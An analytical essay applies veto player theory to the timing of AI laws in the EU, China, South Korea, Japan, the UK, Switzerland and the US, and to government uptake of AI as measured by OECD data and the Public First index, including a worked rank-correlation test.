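*Explaining the Homogeneous Diffusion of COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Across Heterogeneous Countries* (Sebhatu and colleagues, 2020) found that in the rich countries of the OECD, a government's decision to adopt restrictions also depended heavily on what other countries, especially nearby ones, had already done. Stronger democracies were slower to react to the pandemic itself but more influenced by what other countries did.

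Both studies have limited value for predicting how quickly ordinary laws pass. In early 2020 many executives used emergency powers instead of waiting for new statutes, so a count of veto points based on the constitution overstates how many people could stop them. A government that regulates AI through normal legislation cannot bypass veto points this way.

### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Friction can also change the pattern of reform over time. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner examined yearly changes in categories of United States federal spending. Most changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and fewer were moderate than a bell curve would contain. The changes would have formed a bell curve if the government had adjusted steadily to many small pressures.

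Jones and Baumgartner attribute this pattern to friction, meaning everything that makes a new decision harder to make. Friction includes the need to win many people's agreement, but also the limited attention of lawmakers, who can deal with only a few problems at a time. Small problems go unanswered until the pressure is strong enough to overcome the friction, and then policy changes a lot at once.

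Suppose a rule falls one unit further out of date each year. One government updates the rule whenever the gap reaches 1 unit, so it acts every year. Another waits until the gap reaches 5 units, so it acts every five years. After ten years both have moved the rule by 10 units, but the first has made ten changes and the second only two. Someone counting reforms would rank the second government far behind, and someone who looked at it in its fourth year might well call it deadlocked.

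A long period without changes to a country's AI rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules will stay the same, or that the country has many veto players.

### Stable policy that can still adapt

Veto player theory implies that veto players make a government's commitments more credible but its mistakes harder to correct. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) dispute this trade-off in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper. They point out that Chile's policies are more credible than Argentina's, and that Chile also adjusts better when conditions change or a policy fails.

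One of their explanations is that politicians think about who will hold power next. In their model, three parties have ideal policies at the corners of an equilateral triangle. In each of two periods, two parties drawn at random have to agree on a policy, and they settle on the midpoint between their ideal policies. In the first period, they can also lock the policy for the second, for example by writing it into the constitution. Between the periods, conditions change, which shifts what all three parties want.

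Suppose the sides of the triangle have length 1 and each party's loss is the square of its distance from the policy it wants. The two parties in power in the first period can then compare their expected losses in the second period.

- **If they lock the policy**, each loses 1/4 plus *V*, where *V* is the expected square of the shift in conditions.
- **If they leave it open**, each has a two-thirds chance of being in power again and losing 1/4, and a one-third chance of being left out and losing 3/4. The expected loss is 5/12.

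They will lock the policy whenever *V* is below 1/6, giving up the chance to adapt because each fears what the other two might do without it. If all three parties must agree in both periods, nobody can be left out, and locking the policy only adds *V* to everyone's loss. So three veto players keep the policy open in cases where two would lock it.

In the paper's other model, parties bargain repeatedly. A party that wants to break a cooperative arrangement for a quick gain must give up part of that gain to win the consent of every other veto player. With more veto players, it keeps less, so continuing to cooperate becomes more attractive.

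These models show that veto players can make policy more adaptable, but not how often they do. Both results depend on politicians caring enough about the future to look beyond the present deal. Tommasi and colleagues compared 132 countries and found that those scoring higher on version V of Henisz's index also scored higher on adaptability, after allowing for income, region and legal tradition.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, because both measures may partly reflect good government in general. The adaptability scores rest mainly on expert opinion, and version V gives credit for courts only where the rule of law is strong. The researchers also tried a more objective measure of adaptability, based on how far government spending rises and falls with the economy. With all the controls included, the number of veto players had no clear relationship with this measure. The evidence therefore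 gives little reason to think that more veto players make a country more adaptable, but it also doesn't show the loss of adaptability that the theory predicts.

### How much delay to predict from a count

No study described here offers a way to estimate how many months of delay result from having five veto players rather than two. An analyst who knows only those counts can reasonably expect the country with five to make fewer large changes in ordinary times, but should treat that expectation as tentative and be ready to abandon it in a crisis.

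We can estimate the effect more precisely if we know the type of government and the parties' positions. By Angelova and colleagues' figures, a minimal winning coalition whose outermost parties are an average distance apart would make roughly a tenth fewer reforms than one whose parties agree. The most divided coalitions in their data would make about a third fewer. If the missing reforms were only delayed, not dropped, a programme that took a united government two years would take the most divided one three.

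That extra year is near the top of the range the data support, and it applies to a whole programme of social and economic reforms. A government might take up a single AI bill first because the prime minister wants it, or never take it up because one party refuses to discuss it. An analyst can't even predict from the number of veto players whether a technology will be adopted slowly or quickly without first knowing whether those players must approve the technology or the restrictions on it.

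## Timing AI laws under different constitutions

Several governments have legislated on AI within a few years of each other, so the dates of their laws offer a rough test of veto player theory. The table covers four of these laws, plus the 2026 law that amended the EU's. The adoption date is when the legislature held its final vote or, for China, when regulators issued the measures.

| Law | First formal proposal | Adopted | In force | Months to adoption | Months to force |
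|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 37 | 39 |
| EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 November 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 7 | 8 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 3 | 4 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 31 May 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | 7 | 20 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 | 3 | 3 |

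These laws differ greatly in what they demand. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers. China's measures, which apply to generative AI services offered to the public, are administrative rules, so no legislature had to vote on them. China's State Council also put a general AI law on its legislative plan for 2023, but no draft reached the legislature that year. South Korea's act requires labels on AI-generated material and safeguards for "high-impact" systems, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's law has no penalties and mainly sets up a national body to plan AI policy.

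The comparison depends heavily on the start date. South Korea adopted its law 53 months after legislators first introduced AI bills in July 2020, though those bills lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The EU adopted its law 58 months after Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking election as president of the European Commission. Counted from these dates, the EU took about a tenth longer than South Korea, rather than five times as long.

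### Countries without a general AI law

| Legislature | Starting point | Position in early December 2026 | Months so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government promise of legislation, 17 July 2024 | No government AI bill | 29 |
| Switzerland | Government decision on its approach, 12 February 2025 | No general AI law | 22 |
| US Congress | Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced 10 April 2019 | Narrow laws only | 92 |

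Labour's manifesto for the 2024 British election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's bills, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In November 2026 the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The government's AI Security Institute tests such models, but only with the developers' consent. It has no legal power to demand access to them, and ministers have no power to halt a release.

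In February 2025, Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing laws where necessary, instead of adopting a general AI law. It asked officials for a draft by the end of 2026. The draft will then go to public consultation, both chambers of parliament and possibly a referendum.

In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have made large companies assess their automated decision systems for bias and other risks. Its sponsors reintroduced it in later Congresses without success. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists one enacted law, the narrower TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

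### How well the veto count fits the dates

China, which has a single veto player by most counts, issued its rules in three months. The EU took more than three years because it had to satisfy the European Parliament and 27 national governments. The United States and Switzerland have many veto points and no general AI law. We would expect these outcomes from the theory.

Japan and South Korea fit this pattern less well. Japan's governing coalition had lost its lower-house majority in October 2024 and needed other parties' help, yet its bill passed in three months. But the law was weak, and parties agree more easily on small changes to the status quo. In South Korea, the opposition controlled the Assembly while the president could veto its bills. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and 260 of the 264 members present voted for it. The parties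 were fighting over who should govern the country but agreed almost completely about AI, so the number of parties hardly mattered.

The United Kingdom is the hardest case. Labour won a large majority in 2024 and needed no other party's votes to pass the law its manifesto had promised, but it has not passed one. Given that promise, saying that ministers never wanted a law is too simple an explanation. The lack of a law doesn't contradict the theory, which covers only what a government is able to change, but it does show that the number of veto points is a poor guide to whether a government will legislate.

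### Why the EU legislated and Britain held back

Leaders' preferences explain part of the difference. Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation during her candidacy, and most national governments preferred one European rule to 27 different ones. Nearly all the veto players wanted to move away from the status quo in the same direction, so a large change was possible despite their number.

British ministers became less keen on an AI law after taking office. At Labour's 2026 party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this was overstated, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil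 lawsuit but is not forbidden to train.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason on 6 December. He feared that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. The companies that make the models are not veto players, because they have no vote in Parliament, but ministers who expect a company to withhold its product may drop a bill before writing it. Swiss officials similarly left compulsory cover out of their health plans to avoid a referendum. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. American developers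 have kept selling in the EU under the AI Act, which gives Byrne some support, though the EU is a much larger market.

The British government prefers to seek agreement abroad first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes a plan to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to set common standards. The plan would replace a decision that a single party could make alone with one that needs the consent of many governments, including rivals.

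Timing also depends on who controls the agenda. In the EU, only the Commission can formally propose a law of this kind, and its proposal gave the Parliament and the Council of national governments a text to amend. In Britain, the cabinet controls most of the House of Commons' time. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 to create an AI authority. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election stopped the bill before the Commons took it up.

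A British government can seek new powers quickly, sometimes without a separate AI bill. In October 2026 ministers proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is in tension with Reynolds's objections to compulsory testing, although a power that ministers may choose to use is different from a duty covering every new model.

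Potential vetoes shaped the European law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models that underlie chatbots. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three met the population threshold but needed a fourth government. The final text put light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones only on the most powerful, and all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024. Because the objection was on record before the decision, it is better evidence that veto players influenced the law than the length of the negotiations is.

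Lawmakers also made agreement easier by leaving much of the technical detail until after the vote, which moved some of the delay to that stage. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, for high-risk systems and relies on two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out what these mean in practice. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

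### Postponing the EU's high-risk rules

The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament keeps up to date.

Without standards, companies could not be sure how to meet their duties. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council agreed to it about a month before the original deadline. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, sets out the changes.

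| Duty | Original date | New date | Months from the 2021 proposal to the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The EU legislated early but will have taken more than six and a half years to apply the part of the law that most affects automated decisions about people. The law's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

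Veto player theory helps explain why the postponement took only seven months when the original law had taken 37. If the Parliament and Council had failed to agree on the original law, nothing would have changed, but without agreement on the postponement, the high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026 without supporting standards. Few of the players wanted that outcome, so it was easy to agree on an alternative.

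The veto players still limited how much the law changed. The Commission had also proposed dropping a registration duty for providers who decide that their own systems fall outside the high-risk rules. The Parliament and Council kept that duty in a simpler form, and they added a ban on AI tools that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

Opinions differ on whether the extra time protects anyone. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned in Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without that person's knowledge. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained instead that the EU had postponed rules that demand too much without fixing them. Both criticisms could be right, since the postponement leaves the duties largely unchanged but removes their protection for sixteen months.

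### AI bills in the American states

The American states are useful to compare because their constitutions are so alike. Every state except Nebraska has two legislative chambers, and every governor can veto bills.

In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that go with high or low activity on AI. They analysed 385 bills and found at least one in every state. They give the period as January 2023 to October 2025, but also describe the bills as those Brookings tracked for the 2025 legislative sessions. They scored each state on the age of its population, income per head, poverty, the governor's party and how its people vote. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome, rather than estimating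 each condition's separate effect.

Many bills appeared in states with younger populations and Democratic-leaning voters, such as Nevada and Virginia, and in states with high incomes and Democratic governors, such as Massachusetts and Connecticut. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. Few bills appeared in states with Republican-leaning voters, or in states with older populations and either lower incomes or Republican governors. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to act, while others have them but object to regulation.

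The study measures bills introduced, so it cannot show which conditions went with passage. Most veto points come after a bill is introduced, and a legislator may introduce one only to make a statement. The study also does not include divided government among its conditions. But its results suggest that states with nearly the same formal veto points can differ widely in their interest in AI rules.

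In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like most of the legislators, vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An assessor who treated the governor and the legislature as one veto player because they shared a party would not have anticipated the veto.

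### Three proposals before Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart | Form |
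|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent bodies check models, with no binding federal safety standards | House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

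The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the furthest of the proposals from becoming law because nobody has formally introduced it yet. Once introduced, each proposal has to clear the same steps.

1. A committee in the first chamber approves it.
2. The chamber's leaders give it time on the floor, and a majority votes for it.
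3. The other chamber does the same. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes.
4. Both chambers pass an identical text.
5. The president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

Many AI bills stalled in 2026 while waiting for floor votes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports. Leaders can stop a bill without a recorded vote by leaving it off the schedule, so an assessor who looks only at votes will not see who was responsible.

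Agreement between the parties can speed up the early stages of legislation. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a long discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June 2026 and introduced its core as the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that seven weeks is fast for Congress. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

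Disagreement over whether federal law should override state law could be an obstacle. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. That may please Democrats and the states, but it gives Republicans who want a single national rule less reason to vote yes. Not all Republicans want one, however. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

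Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress. The current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three bills will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats are due to take control of Congress that month, which will make it easier for bills like these to get committee approval and floor time, but Donald Trump, a Republican, will still be able to veto them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it at the end of 2027, they would begin in mid-2029. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed.

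### How rules change while their wording stays the same

While lawmakers wait, existing rules can undergo policy drift, meaning that their effects change because circumstances do. Jacob Hacker developed the idea in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), where he argued that American social programmes had come to protect people less well because lawmakers did not update them as work and family life changed. For example, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025 while prices rose by about half, so by 2025 it bought about a third less.

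Veto players can use drift to get a result they could not win by a vote. Suppose a law gives people a level of protection of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and two parties must agree to any change. One wants the level to be 6 and the other wants 2. If the second party proposed cutting protection to 3, the first would veto the cut. Now suppose that AI makes the old rule easier to get around, and protection falls to 3 without any vote. The first party will propose restoring it to 6, but the second will veto the repair because 3 is closer to what it wants.

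A British copyright case over AI is one example. Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging among other things that the company had copied its pictures to train an image generator. Breese reports that by the trial, Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that claim. The law against copying had not changed, but it offered little protection against copying done abroad to build a product that people could use in Britain.

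A law can also drift out of date while lawmakers are still writing it. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council were still working on the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added such a chapter. If the EU had finished in 18 months, its AI law would have had no rules written for the systems that soon mattered most. The slower process helped in this case because lawmakers used the time to amend the bill, whereas delay alone would only have left the old rules in place for longer.

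### Orders for agencies and statutes for companies

A US president can change how federal agencies use AI without a vote in Congress, because the agencies work for the president. Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI in October 2023, and in March 2024 the White House budget office followed it with rules on agencies' own use. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and that April the budget office instructed agencies to remove barriers to adopting AI.

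An executive order can do only so much to promote AI adoption, because Congress still controls the money and statutes still require security and legal reviews. Revoking an order is also easier than reversing its effects, since an agency that has bought a system and trained its staff to use it may keep it long afterward.

Binding rules on private companies normally need a statute, either a new one or an existing one that gives the executive the power to make them. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report when they trained very large models. Trump removed the basis for those reporting duties when he revoked the order.

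A president can tell agencies to use more AI at once, but has to get a bill through both chambers to put lasting limits on what companies build. Congress also finds it easier to legislate for the government's own AI. It put provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI into the defence bill for 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so provisions attached to it avoid the wait for floor time that stops many separate bills.

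A president can also try to weaken the states' rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and allowing the government to withhold infrastructure funds from states that keep them. But the order did not repeal those laws, and a state can defend its law in court.

By late 2026 the asymmetry was weaker in practice than in law. Hashim and colleagues write that the Trump administration was already, in effect, requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An administration can put pressure on companies without a new law, partly because it is a large customer and controls exports, but it cannot easily make such arrangements last. The MONITOR Act would write the approval requirement into statute,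 so a later president would need Congress to remove it.

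## Measuring how fast governments take up AI

A government's uptake of AI has no single date, unlike the adoption of a law. An agency might buy a chatbot one year, let fifty people try it the next and open it to the public a year after that, while some of its staff use a free version from the start. Any of these could count as adoption. Before asking whether veto points slow uptake, an assessor has to choose whether to count strategies, listed systems, staff who use AI, or systems that work at scale.

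### Four things to count

Counting AI strategies is the easiest way to measure government uptake, but the least informative. OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 33 of 36 countries had a strategy for AI in government by the end of 2024, so this measure cannot rank most of them. A strategy also records only what a government intends to do.

Several governments now publish lists of their AI systems, which give more detail. Rankings of governments based on these lists depend heavily on how the lists are read. For example, dividing the number of systems by population changes the order.

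| Government | Entries listed | Entries per million people |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Over 3,600 | 11 |
| Netherlands | Over 1,300 | 72 |
| Estonia | Almost 170 | 124 |
| United Kingdom | 131 | 2 |

The United States ranks first by raw count and third per capita, while Estonia moves from third to first. Neither ranking is a good guide to uptake, because the countries' lists follow different rules. For example, the British list covers algorithmic tools used in decision-making, while the American one includes pilots. The United States requires its agencies to contribute to a central list. Of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey, which did not include the United States, only Australia, Canada and Estonia do the same, and ten others make it optional. A long list may therefore reflect either heavy use of AI or thorough reporting.

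Staff surveys pick up everyday use, including unapproved use that official lists miss. But they usually count an official who asks a chatbot to shorten an email the same as one who relies on AI for every case.

The number of people or cases a system handles would be the most informative measure, but few governments track it. In 2023 Brazil's Alice system, which looks for fraud and errors in public purchasing, analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion. A count of systems would give Alice the same weight as a pilot with a dozen users. Only about a quarter of the 36 countries told the OECD that they had studied the impact of any particular use of AI, and only six had measured the impact across their whole government, so nobody can yet rank governments by how many people or cases their systems handle.

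### What governments tell the OECD

The OECD asked central governments whether they used AI in four areas of their work. Germany and the United States did not take part. The 2025 edition added three countries that had not answered in 2023, so the totals rose faster than uptake did. The middle column excludes those three countries.

| Area of use | 2023 edition (33 countries) | 2025 edition, same 33 | 2025 edition, all 36 |
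|---|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 | 28 | 31 |
| Public services | 22 | 25 | 27 |
| Policymaking | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Oversight and accountability | Not asked | Not asked before | 12 |

Governments have mostly used AI for routine work such as sorting documents. The OECD says they use it less in policymaking because the stakes are higher, the judgements are more contestable and the need for good data is greater.

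A government can answer yes if one ministry uses one AI tool, so the figures count the governments that use AI but don't measure how much they use it. Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye reported using AI in policymaking in the first edition but not in the second, and Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden did the same for public services. These governments may have dropped projects, or a different official may have filled in the form. The figures are also older than the edition's date suggests, since the 2025 edition describes 2023 and 2024.

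The OECD also reports that 14 of the 36 countries require a risk assessment before an agency puts an AI system into use, 12 have internal review committees, and 11 conduct audits after deployment. Assessments and committees can act as bureaucratic veto points, so we might expect the countries that have them to use less AI.

The OECD's country tables show the reverse. The 14 countries with risk assessments use AI in an average of 3.1 of the four areas, compared with 1.8 for the other 22. All seven countries that use it in all four areas (Chile, Estonia, France, Latvia, Luxembourg, Norway and South Korea) have risk assessments.

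Governments may introduce assessments because they already use a lot of AI, and a well-organised administration is likely to be good at both assessing AI and adopting it, so this doesn't show that assessments speed up adoption. The OECD's tables also combine "tools and/or requirements", so some of the 14 may offer agencies only a checklist that gives nobody the power to stop a project. Still, anyone who claims that reviews before deployment keep AI out of government has to explain why the governments that use AI most broadly all have them.

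### What public servants report

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries instead of surveying governments. Public First, a research company, ran the survey for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, with sponsorship from Google. It found that 74% of respondents used AI, and most had started within the past year, but only 18% thought their government used it very effectively.

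The index averages five scores, each from 0 to 100. Enthusiasm covers how people feel about AI, and education covers training and confidence. Enablement is access to approved tools and technical support. Empowerment covers clear rules and direction from leaders, and embedding is how far AI is built into everyday systems. Public First publishes all five scores for each country, and the table gives the three most relevant here.

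| Country | Composite | Enthusiasm | Enablement | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | 79 | 55 | 69 |
| Singapore | 58 | 65 | 50 | 61 |
| India | 58 | 71 | 48 | 59 |
| South Africa | 55 | 63 | 49 | 54 |
| Brazil | 49 | 60 | 41 | 46 |
| United Kingdom | 47 | 47 | 47 | 49 |
| United States | 45 | 43 | 45 | 46 |
| Germany | 44 | 49 | 41 | 42 |
| Japan | 43 | 51 | 44 | 39 |
| France | 42 | 46 | 42 | 39 |

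Despite its name, the index measures conditions for using AI more than use itself. It also describes a single moment, so it doesn't measure speed. A country could score well because its officials like AI and know the rules, even if they were slow to take it up.

The samples are small for ranking countries. According to Public First's *Methodology*, online panels recruited about 300 respondents in each country and paid them a small reward. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way on a figure such as 45%. For the composite scores, the margin depends on how much individual scores vary. If their standard deviation were 20 points, a gap between two countries would need to exceed about 3 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the bottom four countries in the table are all within 3 points of each other. People who join online panels are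 also probably more at ease with technology than their colleagues, perhaps especially in countries where fewer people are online.

Google sells AI and cloud services to governments, and it would benefit from some of the advice published with the index, such as moving to the cloud and working with "trusted technology providers". This is no reason to think anyone altered the answers, but it is worth remembering when reading the scores. The index treats more enthusiasm and more use as better, so a country whose officials are cautious for good reason loses points.

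### How France can lead one ranking and come last in another

Only four countries appear in both sets of data, and the two sources put them in very different orders.

| Country | Areas of AI use reported to the OECD (of 4) | Risk assessment before use | Public First composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | Yes | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | No | 47 |
| Brazil | 3 | No | 49 |
| Japan | 1 | Yes | 43 |

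The OECD singles out France for meeting every item in its measure of AI maturity. The measure is part of a wider index of digital government, which the OECD says covers strategies, policy levers and monitoring rather than specific services. France has a law that makes agencies explain automated decisions to the people affected, a public register of algorithms, and an incubator that helped develop eight AI products in 2024. A government can have all of these even if most of its officials have never used an AI tool.

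In Public First's survey of officials, about 45% of French respondents said they never used AI at work, and only 27% said their organisation had invested in AI tools, Min reported for Euronews in *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI*. The two sources also cover different parts of the state, since the OECD asked about central government, whereas 54% of Public First's respondents across the ten countries worked for local or regional bodies. Timing can't explain the gap, because Public First ran its survey in November and December 2025, about a year after the OECD's data end, when France had had longer to spread its tools.

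*The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, an April 2026 report by French government inspectors at IGAS, fits both results. It describes adoption as under way but "recent, varied and often poorly coordinated", with ministries, local authorities, hospitals and the employment service moving at different rates. France seems to have set up central structures for AI well before most government staff had much AI to use. The OECD data are the better source for studying French safeguards, while the survey is better for judging whether a French official is likely to have an approved tool.

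### Testing the index against veto points

If veto points slow adoption, countries with more of them should score lower. A rank correlation tests this by comparing the order of countries on two lists. It runs from 1, when the orders match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

For the veto points, the simplest measure is the number of bodies that Henisz's index counts besides the executive. The calculation has four steps.

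1. Rank the countries by their composite score, with the highest first. Countries that tie share the average of their places, so Singapore and India each get 2.5.
2. Rank them by number of bodies, with the most first. Six countries have three bodies and share places 2 to 7, which gives each of them 4.5.
3. Subtract the average rank, 5.5, from every rank, and multiply each country's two results. A negative product means that the country stands high on one list and low on the other.
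4. Add up the products, then divide by the total that a perfect match would give.

| Country | Rank by score | Bodies | Rank by bodies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 | 10 | −20.25 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 2 | 8.5 | −9.00 |
| India | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.00 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Brazil | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 8.5 | 1.50 |
| United States | 7 | 4 | 1 | −6.75 |
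| Germany | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | −2.50 |
| Japan | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | −3.50 |
| France | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | −4.50 |

The products add up to −40. The divisor comes from squaring each rank's distance from 5.5 and adding the squares for each list, which gives 82 for the scores and 64.5 for the bodies. The correlation is therefore

*ρ* = −40 / √(82 × 64.5) = −0.55

Countries with more veto points tend to score lower, as the theory predicts. But with ten cases, a coefficient must be at least about 0.65, positive or negative, to differ reliably from zero. Unrelated lists would produce one as large as 0.55 about one time in ten.

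Saudi Arabia and Singapore account for most of the negative correlation. Without them, and with the other eight countries ranked again, it shrinks to −0.11. Six of the eight have three bodies, so they tie in the middle and the result depends only on the United Kingdom, with two bodies, and the United States, with four. These two rank next to each other on the index. With eight cases, a coefficient would have to reach about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant.

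The result also depends on Henisz leaving out the courts in Brazil and South Africa, which is a doubtful choice. Adding those courts weakens the ten-country correlation to −0.33. If we then drop Saudi Arabia and Singapore again, the correlation becomes +0.29, meaning that countries with more veto points score slightly higher.

The results barely change when using only the enablement score, which comes closest to measuring whether officials can get approved tools. Its correlation with Henisz's original codings is −0.58 for all ten countries and −0.11 for the eight.

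So the index gives no good evidence either way on whether constitutional veto points slow adoption. Ten countries are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. The count may also be the wrong one, since it covers bodies that can stop a law, while an agency buying software has to satisfy its own lawyers and security reviewers instead. Among the six countries with three bodies, composite scores run from 42 in France to 58 in India, which is two-thirds of the table's full range, so something other than the number of bodies must account for that spread.

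### Enthusiasm and leaders' backing

Officials' enthusiasm may explain why some countries score higher than others. The five countries with the most enthusiastic officials also have the five highest composite scores. The gap between the highest and lowest countries is 36 points for enthusiasm but only 14 for enablement, or access to tools.

Part of this follows from the index's design, because enthusiasm makes up a fifth of the composite. But averaging only the other four scores hardly changes the order. The United Kingdom moves ahead of Brazil, and Japan and France tie for last. It is harder to rule out that people who like AI also rate their training, tools and managers more favorably. If so, all five scores partly measure national attitudes toward AI.

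Enthusiasm may also increase AI use. Public First reports that 86% of public servants in high-enthusiasm workplaces said AI use had increased over the past year, compared with 27% in low-enthusiasm ones. Even where AI was well embedded in an organisation's systems, 39% of those in low-enthusiasm workplaces had never used an AI tool. We can't tell from these figures which came first, since people may become keen on AI because they have used it and found it helpful.

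Backing from leaders raises a different problem, because adjusting for it may remove some of the effect an analyst is looking for. A ruler who faces no veto players can back AI without bargaining, so this backing may be part of how few veto points lead to fast adoption. Public First credits Saudi Arabia's position to a clear national strategy from the top and to staff who know they have permission. A press release, Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*, reports that around two-thirds of the country's public servants use AI daily. But leaders can also back AI in a country with many veto points. India's government has promoted AI to the public with free courses, and 83% of its public sector workers are optimistic about the technology.

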